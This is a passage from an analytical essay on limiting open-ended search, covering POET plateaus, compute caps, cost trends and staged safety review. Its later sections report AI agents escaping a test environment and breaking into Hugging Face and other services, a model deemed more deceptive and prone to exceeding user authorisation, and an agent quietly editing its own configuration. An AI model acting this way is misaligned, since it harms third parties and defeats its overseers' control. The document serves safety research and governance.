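| | POET, 2019 runs | Enhanced POET, 2020 runs |
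|---|---|---|
| Iterations | Up to 25,200 | 60,000 |
| Active courses | 20 | 40 |
| Training walks with all courses active | Up to 258 million | Up to 1.2 billion |
| Cores and days | 256 cores, about 10 days | 750 cores, about 12 days |
| Core-hours per run | About 61,000 | About 216,000 |

The 2020 runs used 3.5 times as much computing, but they also had twice as many active courses, different software and a different encoding, so the table doesn't show that the extra computing got POET past its plateau. Comparing the two systems within the 2020 experiments is more useful, and there the original plateaued long before the end.

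Enhanced POET also produced courses that other methods could not master. The team picked three courses from each of five runs, one solved early, one midway and one late, and gave two standard training algorithms as much simulated walking time as POET had spent on each course. They also tried both algorithms with a curriculum that gradually changed the ground from flat to its final shape. These methods could solve the early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

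### Why the curves flattened or slowed

Wang and colleagues attribute the original POET's plateau to its encoding. They argue that the search could vary only a few regular obstacle types and gradually ran out of new courses. But the run can't have tried every course the encoding allows. With the 2019 step sizes, a stump's height can take 26 values from 0 to 5. A course specifies a range of heights, which gives 351 possible ranges, and gap widths have another 351. Stumps and gaps together allow 123,201 combinations, before counting rough ground.

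In the 2020 setup, POET tried to create new courses every 150 iterations, or about 133 times before the plateau. Even if it had added ten courses each time, it would have used only about 1% of those combinations. It must have run out of courses that were different enough from earlier ones, hard enough to teach the walkers something and still possible to cross. The number of such courses depends on the walkers and the definition of novelty as well as the encoding.

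There are still good reasons to think the encoding caused the original POET's plateau. Original and Enhanced POET used walkers with the same body and the same size of network, so neither of these can by itself explain why only the original plateaued. The new novelty measure and transfer rule seem to have had too little effect to explain the difference. With the old encoding, the new novelty measure produced the same diversity and difficulty as the old one but needed 82% more training steps. The new transfer rule reached the same results as the old one with 20% fewer steps. However, the ANNECS comparison changed the encoding, novelty measure and transfer rule all at once. A long run with the old encoding and the new novelty measure and transfer rule would isolate the encoding's effect.

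The team explains the slowdown in Enhanced POET differently, saying that the courses had become harder, so walkers needed more training before their courses qualified to produce new ones. The paper doesn't show the data behind this claim, but the 2019 averages are consistent with it, since the hardest courses took over three times as long to solve as the easiest graded ones. If the explanation is right, the slowdown provides no evidence about the search space. More training per iteration should restore some of the lost pace, which would make compute the limiting factor again.

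Wang and colleagues don't expect that to last forever. They think a world of obstacle courses will inevitably run out of new courses that the walker could physically cross, and that ANNECS would then stop rising. They attribute this limit to the world and consider the algorithm itself arguably unbounded. No finished run supports either part of this forecast, because Enhanced POET was still producing new courses when its 60,000 iterations ended.

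In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) suspected that the limit was the walker's network instead. They argued that a network of fixed size will eventually lack the capacity for harder courses. They compared Enhanced POET with a version in which the walkers' networks could gain nodes and connections during the run. To save computing, they used 20 active courses rather than 40.

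With the original network of two 40-unit layers, ANNECS rose more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. A smaller network with two 20-unit layers solved far fewer courses. In the best version with growing networks, ANNECS kept rising steadily. Nasir and colleagues conclude that fixed networks stagnate once courses become complex enough, and that a larger fixed network would only postpone this.

The comparison between the two fixed networks supports them, since both used the same training method and the larger network did better. The results from the growing networks are harder to interpret. The most successful version generally had fewer nodes than the fixed networks it outperformed, so size alone can't explain its success. It also used a different training method, a genetic algorithm that breeds whole populations of networks, and a different rule for transferring walkers. Versions with growing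 networks performed poorly when transfer was random or absent. Any of these differences might explain the result. Each version also ran with only two random seeds, because a single run took between 50,000 and 200,000 CPU hours.

The choice of budget also affects this comparison. The growing networks needed many more trial walks per iteration and took about three times as long to run. Their curves kept rising when plotted against iterations, but a cap on evaluations would have stopped them after far fewer iterations than the other networks, and their advantage might have been smaller.

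In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) removed the other limit named in the 2019 paper, the fixed body. They let POET change the length and width of the walker's leg segments by up to 75% in either direction. Searches that evolve a body and its controller together often settle on one body too early, because a controller adapted to one set of legs performs badly when the legs change. Populations that evolved on POET's courses kept more varied bodies than those trained on two hand-made sets of courses.

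That is a plausible way to postpone a plateau, since longer legs can clear wider gaps, but the experiment was too small to test it. Each run took about 1,895 CPU hours, or 3% of a 2019 POET run. The new bodies also have limits, so they would enlarge the search space without making it unbounded.

### Searches that write their own worlds

POET created new courses by random mutation. Researchers have since used language models to create environments, drawing on what people have written about physics, games and robots. *LLM-POET*, a follow-up described in the survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), uses a language model to propose increasingly difficult terrain for soft-bodied robots. The survey still describes open-ended design of bodies, controllers and environments as a collection of emerging ideas rather than a unified method. Another survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering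 for Large Language Models* (2026), notes that research has typically treated environments as fixed, and argues that they should change with the abilities of the agents inside them.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) is the work most directly relevant to the POET plateaus. Its search creates tasks with a language model rather than from a list of obstacles or a landscape network. The language model looks at some earlier tasks, including failures, and describes a new one in words. It then writes the Python code for the world, the reward and the test of success. A model compares the task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. If the agent can't learn the task, the system may revise it several times before recording it as a failure.

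Faldor and colleagues measured progress with a stricter version of ANNECS. The original measure counts any course that is solvable and suitably difficult, even a trivial variation on an earlier one. ANNECS-OMNI also requires that a language model classifies the new task as interesting, given those already solved. In five runs with trained agents, this count kept rising "for as long as we could afford to run it". Versions without the archive or the judgement of interest scored significantly lower.

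These runs did not flatten, but they were very short. In one of them, agents solved 16 tasks and failed at six, and the system rejected one as uninteresting. Original POET also kept up with Enhanced POET early on, so a rising curve over a couple of dozen tasks doesn't rule out a later plateau. In a longer run of 200 iterations, the tasks progressed from kicking balls to delivering objects and crossing moving platforms, but the team skipped the training and assumed that agents would succeed at every task. That run tested whether the language model would keep producing new tasks without testing whether an agent could keep learning from them.

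The count also depends on automatic judges. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the success detector 72.7% of the time about whether an agent had completed its task. Because language models both propose the tasks and judge how interesting they are, a rising count may partly reflect preferences the models share.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas and Hazra, 2026) extends the approach to the agents by having language models write both the environments and the agents' policies as code. In a zero-sum game between the two, the models write new environments that expose weaknesses in the policies, then new policies to address those weaknesses. In tests on urban driving, mazes and geometric navigation, the environments became progressively more complex. As with OMNI-EPIC, these results show that the search made progress during the period observed, but not where a longer run would level off.

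*TerraLingua* (2026) criticises POET for keeping the same representation throughout a run and for still rewarding agents for completing a set task. Its agents are language models that live on a grid, must find food, and die when their energy or lifespan runs out. They can leave notes for later agents to read, edit or destroy. The grid and the list of ten basic actions stay fixed, but a note can contain any text, so the notes, which are the part of the world that accumulates, have no fixed encoding.

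The results in *TerraLingua* include attempts at government, a division of labour and families of notes that build on earlier ones. Late in one run, agents posted orders to report to a command hub, then manifestos for independence, then orders again. Whether such a cycle is continued invention or a plateau depends on who is judging. A separate language model does much of this judging, and it only examines the run's records from outside, so the agents can't adapt to its judgements. Flat curves in long-running biological experiments and simulations raise a similar doubt, because the chosen measure may fail to detect continued change.

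In worlds written in code, a task may go unsolved only because it is faulty, a further problem that POET's simple terrain largely avoided. *LegoEnv* (2026) gives evidence of this, though its system has a fixed objective, which is to produce training material for AI agents. One round admitted 4,662 environments, and a stronger "teacher" model attempted each one eight times. It failed every attempt in 1,324 of them, although the tasks looked reasonable. About three-quarters of those 1,324 environments were faulty. Some, for instance, had an automatic checker that required a value the task had never mentioned. The other quarter were sound tasks that the teacher couldn't solve.

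ANNECS does not count unsolved environments, whatever the reason they went unsolved. If a search produced more faulty environments as they grew more complicated, its curve could flatten while many new, solvable environments remained to be found. The cause would then be faulty code rather than the budget or the search space. *LegoEnv* traced 997 repairs to 33 root causes, so a few corrections to the code might end such a plateau.

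OMNI-EPIC still has one limit that, like POET's, is set before the run. All its tasks run in a single physics simulator, and its main experiments use one robot with six possible actions. Faldor and colleagues name the simulator as the main reason their system can't yet create every possible learning environment. They propose letting the search download and modify other simulators, or write new ones, since a general programming language can in principle describe any environment that a computer can run. That would remove the kind of limit that a developer could read from the maximum values in POET's settings. The search would still be limited by its language model and its agents, but a developer couldn't look up those limits before the run.

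## The view that a budget only delays discovery

A budget ends one run, but the search can continue afterwards. Its developer can resume it from the archive, another group can run a similar search for longer, and the same money buys more computing every year. If any of these leads to the artifact that the budget kept the first run from finding, the budget only delayed its discovery.

Researchers usually make this argument about the computing used to train a single model, often in debates over legal thresholds that trigger extra scrutiny. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that a fixed threshold is likely to fail because the relationship between computing and risk changes so quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. *Increased Compute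 Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how a capability spreads as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. The developers who spend the most reach it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. Applying either argument to open-ended search is an inference.

### Continuing a stopped search

In the earlier five-step example, a run capped at 50 trials has a 0.015% chance of reaching the result. Ten such runs that start from scratch have about a 0.15% chance between them. If each run starts from the archive left by the one before, the ten runs amount to one run of 500 trials, and the chance is 56%. A cap on each run therefore achieves little unless the developer also deletes the archive or counts every run against one shared budget.

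Deleting the archive doesn't help much if its contents are already public. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* began with a coding agent that solved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and after 80 iterations it had one that solved 50%. Its developers released the code and described improvements such as better editing tools and a peer-review step. They also found that the improvements carried over to other language models and tasks. Anyone starting a new search could build these improvements into the first agent instead of using a budget to rediscover them.

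Starting from a trained model offers a similar shortcut. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. A cap on fine-tuning would have to be extremely tight to make up for the work already done in the original training.

If one developer stops alone, a competitor may reach the same point within a few months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress at that rate. This estimate is for general-purpose models, but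 many recent open-ended systems use such models to do the searching.

### How long a cap holds

Pilz and colleagues describe how spending on computing becomes performance in two stages. Hardware prices determine how many operations an investment i buys, b = f_h(i), and algorithms determine what performance those operations produce, p = f_a(b). Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of at least 3.8 a year.

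Suppose that a result costs R times the cap today, and that its cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it costs R/gᵗ times the cap. It becomes affordable when gᵗ = R, so the cap holds for

t = ln R / ln g years.

A result that needs 100 times the cap stays out of reach for 4.2 years if g is 3, for 2.6 years if g is 6, and for 2 years if g is 10. The delay grows only logarithmically as the cap tightens, so cutting the cap to a tenth adds 2.1 years when g is 3 and one year when g is 10.

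The value of g depends on the unit of the budget. Pilz and colleagues report that computing power per dollar from graphics chips doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Better image-recognition algorithms halved the operations needed for a given accuracy every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Only better algorithms loosen a cap on operations, so at these rates it would delay a result with R = 100 by 5 years. Cheaper computing and better algorithms both loosen a cap on money, so it would delay the same result by 3.6 years. A cap on evaluations loosens when each candidate becomes more likely to succeed, which neither trend measures.

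Estimates of g for language models vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 for the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports an earlier estimate of 2.83. Ho and colleagues find faster progress than previous studies but consider the results broadly consistent.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the price of running a finished model. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the researchers looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves little room for a mark-up, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining fall in price was a factor of about 3 a year.

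| Estimate | Source | Fall in cost per year | Years a cap holds if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing for a given performance | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 6.6 to 2.6 |
| The same, from an earlier study | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.83 times | 4.4 |
| Running a model, algorithms only | Gundlach and colleagues | About 3 times | 4.2 |
| Running a model, total price | Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times | 2.9 to 2.0 |
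| Lowest-scoring models on a hard science test | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.7 times | 8.7 |
| Highest-scoring models on the same test | Gundlach and colleagues | 31 times | 1.3 |
| Price per unit of text, an earlier estimate | Gundlach and colleagues | 10 to 1,000 times | 2.0 to 0.7 |

Depending on the estimate, a cap with the same hundredfold margin lasts from eight months to nearly nine years. The estimates differ partly because the studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a price per unit of text doesn't count the extra text that newer models generate while reasoning. They also find that prices fell fastest for the highest-scoring models, which probably matter most for a new and dangerous result.

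*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to expect slower erosion under a fixed cap. It argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from replacing an older type of network with the transformer and rebalancing model size against the amount of training data. The benefit of both changes depends on scale, and developers were then increasing their computing about fourfold a year. If that explanation is right, some of the gain went only to developers who kept increasing their computing, and g would be lower for a search held to a small budget.

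None of these figures describes open-ended search, where much of the cost may lie outside the language model. Suppose half the cost of a run goes on language-model calls, which get ten times cheaper every year, and half on physics simulation, which gets 1.4 times cheaper every year. A result at R = 100 would then take about 11 years to become affordable, compared with two if all the costs fell tenfold every year. After about a year, simulation makes up most of the remaining cost, so cheaper language models hardly help.

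### A better searcher on the same budget

The formula also assumes that the compute needed for a result falls smoothly. Hooker gives an example of a much sharper drop. In 2012, a Google experiment used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. She adds that a new network design can make any existing threshold irrelevant.

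A better searcher could find more within the same budget. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that early self-improving programs had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, where few changes were useful. Language models can propose changes in ordinary language and working code, which leaves far fewer possibilities to try.

In the five-step example, a searcher ten times as likely to complete each step needs a tenth as many trials if it keeps an archive. The original budget seemed safest when the searcher had to complete all five steps in a single trial, but the reduction in that case is far larger, from an average of ten billion trials to 100,000.

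Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark in which five language models had the same budget for each of 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each problem. An attempt ended when the model produced a proof or disproof that a computer could verify, or when it had used $300 or 72 hours. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and the other three models solved none.

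The searcher is a more likely explanation than chance for Astra solving two problems and the older model none. The totals alone could be luck, since a model with a 3% chance on each problem would have a 13% chance of solving none of the 68. But Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the benchmark, that Astra solved the same two problems in all ten of its completed attempts at them, which cost between $47 and $271 each. The older model failed at both with $300 available.

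Spending more also helped. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra brought its total to five problems. Computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total. Another 172 attempts, on 56 other problems, produced nothing.

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
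|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, at $300 per problem | 0 | 2 |
| Astra's total spending from about $20,000 to over $220,000 | 2 | 5 |

The sample is small, and the extra attempts didn't follow the benchmark's fixed procedure. Still, on these problems a new model made about as much difference as an elevenfold increase in spending.

The results also allow a rough test of the delay formula. Astra twice disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, once for $405 and once for $1,384. With a cap of $300, R is 1.35 for the cheaper attempt and 4.6 for the other. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the cap would have delayed the disproof by about two months based on the cheaper attempt, or by as much as eleven based on the other. Two other attempts at the same conjecture failed, so R depends partly on chance even with the same model and a known target. In open-ended search,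 nobody has specified the result in advance, so a developer can't calculate R until someone has found the result.

The cheaper disproof came from a run that was supposed to stop at $300. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to hit the $300 limit had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the costs and removed the disproof from the benchmark score, but the model had still found it. One practical weakness of money caps is that they depend on knowing the price during the run.

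Other groups soon solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's online record, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by people or AI systems by 29 October 2026, including 15 of the 66 that Astra had failed to solve within its budget. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the amount of computing behind such announcements is often undisclosed, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from larger budgets and how much from a better model.

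The program around the language model can matter too. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiments, the full system outperformed a version in which the original agent made every modification and a version that always built on the latest agent instead of choosing from an archive. The full system also saved compute by testing each new agent on ten tasks first and giving longer tests mainly to agents that did well. But more elaborate programs don't always help. The Erdős agents could delegate work to copies of themselves and consult a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an earlier test on other open conjectures in which neither feature improved on a basic agent.

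All of these searches have a score to maximise or a target to reach. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* scores its agents on coding tests, and an Erdős attempt ends when a proof passes the checker. A searcher that does better on such tasks won't necessarily produce a wider variety of artifacts when it is given no goal.

A larger budget also helps little if the searcher can't use it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a legal threshold could match models above it by using more computing to answer each question. It adds that the gains plateau, and that getting past a plateau takes substantial research. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more computing per answer might waste most of it. A result could then remain out of reach long after the formula predicts it should be within budget, until somebody improves the searcher.

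### What the extra time is worth

Supporters of a cap can accept most of this and still want the delay. Pilz and colleagues describe the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users as a critical period. In that time, leading developers can share what they know with governments and use their better models to build defences, such as tools that find software vulnerabilities before attackers do. Governments can restrict what an attacker would need, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If a defence takes three years to build, a cap gives enough time if it holds for 4.2 years but not if it holds for 2.6. Whether the same cap is useful can therefore depend on which value of g is right.

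The critical period in that account begins when a leading developer finds the capability and can study it. A compute cap works earlier, by delaying its discovery. People would have more time, but they wouldn't know what to prepare for, especially if the search was supposed to produce things nobody had thought of. A year of delay before discovery is therefore less useful for building specific defences than a year between discovery and spread. People could still use the earlier year to improve general protections, such as isolating the computers that run the search and testing artifacts before releasing them.

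Some risks have no good defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, and they also consider models that nobody can control. They discuss a proposal for developers to pause together if they encounter capabilities that are too dangerous. In such cases a delay might be worthwhile even if nobody used it to prepare, because the harm would come later. But Pilz and colleagues think a pause is likely to work only while few developers have access to the capability. During a long pause, falling costs would let more people develop the dangerous models, and preventing that might require global coordination and strict oversight of computing.

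A developer or regulator can also lower the cap as costs fall. If the cap shrinks by a factor of c every year, the delay becomes

t = ln R / ln(g/c) years,

as long as c is smaller than g. For R = 100 and g = 3, halving the cap every year extends the delay from 4.2 to 11.4 years. Cutting it to a third every year would keep the result out of reach indefinitely, but after four years only 1/81 of the original budget would be left for everything else the search might find. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls for more research into the trends that regulators would need to follow. It regards "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the algorithms, as a highly promising measure.

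An adjustable limit can also move the other way. Hooker recommends a threshold that updates automatically to a percentile of the models released that year. This suits a regulator who wants to scrutinize the most advanced models. As a cap on search, it could backfire, because the limit would rise whenever developers as a group used more computing.

The delay view also has an exception for discoveries outside the search space, which more computing cannot reach. POET's 2019 settings ruled out an 11-unit gap, so cheaper computing could not have produced one. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* keeps every agent in its archive available as a parent, so its developers say that any path to improvement "remains feasible given sufficient compute". Their claim covers only paths made of changes that the agents can propose, and the language model behind the agents stayed the same throughout. It also sets no upper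 limit on the compute needed. But someone who continues a search can replace the language model or rewrite the settings, and then the exception no longer applies.

Another objection is that unused computing accumulates while a cap is in force. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training computing for the largest models at about 5 times a year. If algorithms also improve by a factor of 3 each year, a developer who starts with a budget equal to the cap but can expand it would gain a factor of 15 every year and reach a result with R = 100 after 1.7 years.

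Suppose every developer obeys a fixed cap on operations for three years, then drops it, while chipmakers and researchers carry on as before. By the end of the third year, better algorithms have made searches 27 times more efficient, but finding a result with R = 100 still takes more operations than the cap allows. When the cap ends, developers can also use 125 times as much computing, for a combined factor of 3,375.

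| R | Affordable without a cap | Affordable with a three-year cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | After 1.7 years | After 3 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000 | After 2.6 years | After 3 years | 0.4 years |
| 3,000 | After 3.0 years | After 3 years | Almost none |

The cap makes all three results feasible on the same day, whereas without it people would have had more than a year between the first and the last. If each result needs its own defence, the cap has given people more time before the first result but less time between results.

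The table assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the same rate even if they weren't allowed to use them for larger searches. They might do so for other products, but a cap lasting several years would probably discourage some investment. A large stock of chips also can't complete an open-ended search instantly. Each round builds on artifacts from earlier ones, so extra processors can test more candidates at once but can't start a round before those artifacts exist. If a result needs a long sequence of rounds, developers would have at least some time to watch for it after the cap ended.

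## The view that a run should be stopped by what it produces

A compute cap ends a harmless run and a dangerous one at the same point, so a search that goes wrong in its first hour can continue until it reaches the cap. Some researchers would rather limit a search according to the artifacts it produces, and Sheth and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They want developers to restrict how far each artifact departs from earlier ones and to test for danger throughout the run. They would limit compute only to avoid waste.

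### How a judgement of safety expires

Their starting point is the observer from the definition of open-endedness. Write M(t) for what the observer knows at time t, and h(t′) for the harm done by the artifact that appears at a later time t′. The estimated risk of that artifact is

R(t, t′) = E[h(t′) | M(t)],

which is the average harm to expect given that knowledge. The artifact counts as acceptably safe if R(t, t′) ≤ ε, where ε is a chosen threshold. Approval at time t fails to cover the run if there are times t < t′ < t* with

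R(t, t′) ≤ ε and R(t, t*) > ε.

Suppose h is 1 if an artifact causes an accident and 0 if it doesn't, so its risk is the probability of an accident. Suppose also that the threshold is 1 in 1,000. At round 100, the observer estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000 for the artifact of round 101 and 1 in 50 for the artifact of round 500, so only the round 101 artifact passes.

In this example the observer already expects trouble by round 500 and can stop sooner. It would be worse if the observer put both risks at 1 in 10,000 and was wrong about round 500. The formula leaves that case out because both estimates use only what the observer knows at round 100. Sheth and colleagues address it in their argument about unpredictability, which is that the more novel a later artifact is, the less reason the observer has to trust an early estimate of its harm.

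A run can be unsafe even if the risk of every artifact is estimated correctly. If 10,000 artifacts each carry an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of causing an accident, all of them pass the threshold, but the chance of at least one accident is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would have to stop after about 100 artifacts. A rule about individual artifacts therefore also needs a limit on their number, which a budget can set.

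### Budgets for complexity and novelty

Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets for complexity or novelty, which limit how much or how quickly artifacts can change from one to the next. The aim is to stop artifacts from becoming complex faster than people can learn to understand them.

POET's mutations worked in small steps, such as raising the maximum stump height by 0.2 units. But 25 such steps add up to 5 units, the tallest stump the settings allowed, so limiting the size of each step only slows the increase. Also capping the number of generations limits the total increase, because ten such steps can add no more than 2 units. This is a rare case in which a developer can calculate before the run what a generation cap rules out.

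Another of their proposals would keep the search within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe. If the developer measures every artifact against the same safe starting point, the search can never go beyond that distance. But if each approved artifact becomes a new reference point, the permitted region moves with the search, and 25 approvals can lead to the 5-unit stump again.

Distance is also harder to measure in programs than in obstacle courses, since deleting one line can remove a safeguard. Sheth and colleagues describe a report that the OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and that people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Each night's addition might have fitted within a modest novelty budget. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate novelty and risk where no formal measure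 exists. But the judgments of OMNI-EPIC's automatic judge often differed from people's even on whether an agent had completed its task, which is a simpler question.

They expect such limits to involve trade-offs. In their "impossible triangle", improving any two of speed, novelty and safety makes the third worse. They illustrate this claim with OpenClaw's rapid growth and security problems but don't prove it. Speed here means the rate at which new artifacts appear, so limiting it is the closest they come to limiting the run itself. A slower search gives people more time to examine each artifact, but if it still produces the same number of artifacts, there are just as many chances for something to go wrong.

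### Finding good artifacts without testing dangerous ones

Stopping a run because of an artifact it produces can come too late, since the search has to produce the artifact first. For example, a robot controller can wreck the robot while it is being tested. Ecoffet and colleagues call the problem of finding good artifacts without ever evaluating catastrophic ones "selective discovery".

They suggest two benchmarks for it but report no results for either. In the simpler one, novelty search must find as many different behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. The other uses a search that keeps the best artifact in each of many niches. Experimenters give it lists of desirable and forbidden niches, and it must score highly in the desirable ones without ever finding a high-scoring artifact in a forbidden one. It steers by choosing which niches supply the parents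 of new artifacts.

Someone has to list what is forbidden before the run, which is difficult when the search is meant to produce things nobody has thought of. A parent from a harmless niche may also have offspring in a forbidden one, and a rule that avoids every suspicious parent may remove the stepping stones to a desirable niche.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could steer the search while it runs, as well as stop a harmful agent. They might select parents, change the incentives or breed further from the finished artifacts. A program could learn people's preferences and apply them automatically, so that this requires less human attention. Earlier experiments had shown that human input can make novelty search more efficient, but whether it makes the artifacts safer remained to be studied. Ecoffet and colleagues do not include run length among their controls, and they mention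 a fixed interval only in the experiment on chance described earlier.

### Releasing a budget in stages

Neither paper sets out a procedure for combining a budget with examination of the artifacts, but their proposals suggest one:

1. **Run.** The search uses one part, or tranche, of its budget, such as 10,000 evaluations.
2. **Freeze.** The program saves the archive and stops. No artifact leaves the isolated system.
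3. **Examine.** Reviewers test the new artifacts, including under conditions that the search didn't use. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest changing the physical constants in POET's simulator as a stand-in for the real world, because they expect many near-term failures to occur when an artifact leaves its simulation.
4. **Decide.** The developer releases the next tranche, removes some artifacts from the archive, changes the settings or ends the run.

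AI companies have used a related scheme for training single models. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a draft policy under which OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least once for every doubling of effective training compute. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies typically require tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development.

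A doubling schedule suits a search less well. If a run of 100,000 evaluations stopped for examination at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, the last stop would come at 64,000, and the remaining 36,000 evaluations would run without a check. Stopping every 10,000 evaluations would keep any unchecked stretch to 10,000 at most.

Any interval between tests can be too long. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework* notes that in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and argues that a model's risks could conceivably change within a threefold increase or less. Tests at every doubling of compute would fall at least twice within a fivefold increase, but they could miss the start of a faster change.

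The right tranche size for an open-ended search depends on the searcher. In the five-step example, a search has only a 0.3% chance of reaching the result within its first 100 trials, so examiners who stop it then would almost always do so before it reaches the result. With a searcher ten times as likely to complete each step, the chance rises to about 98%, and the tranche would have to shrink to about ten trials to keep the chance as low as before. A developer who puts a better language model into a search would therefore have to shorten the tranches too, without knowing in advance by how much.

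Seeing an intermediate artifact helps only if the examiner understands where it might lead. In the POET run with the crouching walker, an examiner who froze the search at iteration 1,000 would have found that walker still on the flat course. A walker training on another course replaced it 175 iterations later. Someone who examined only the flat course would have had no reason to expect the change.

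Examiners who find a problem can try to correct it without ending the run, though evidence from biology on such corrections is mixed. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to deal with a problem, the toads caused ecological havoc without reducing it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training in 2026, partly because of what its models had done. This included reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for success at tasks. These runs had objectives, so they are only indirect evidence about open-ended search, but they show what a developer stopped in practice and what it required before restarting.

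Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services. Separately, early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "critical" level of cyberattack capability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to both. OpenAI paused parts of its AI development, which Forlini says it had never done before over safety concerns.

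Another pause followed in September, after a misconfiguration briefly gave a research model limited internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the pause lasted until October 1.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What it required before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, after the July incident | Different for each type of work | A separate check that each type of work could safely resume |
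| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, attempts to break it, and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | Smaller runs to check the safeguards, and more evidence of aligned behaviour |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after the September incident | Until October 1 | Tighter security and no internet access during frontier training |

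When OpenAI stopped the work in July and September, the models had already got past their restrictions. The finding about Astra is closer to what supporters of examination want, since it came from evidence of what the model could do rather than from damage it had done. OpenAI mostly responded by improving the safeguards around its runs, but it delayed the largest run while smaller ones went ahead, so the amount of computing still mattered to a decision based on behaviour.

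OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. The company withheld this artifact but still hoped to use the same base model for further training, as what research on open-ended search calls a stepping stone.

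On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, to training, but treats a full safety case as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

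卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news article, describes a process in which a colleague from another team would write a dissenting report looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team would have to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them. They cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

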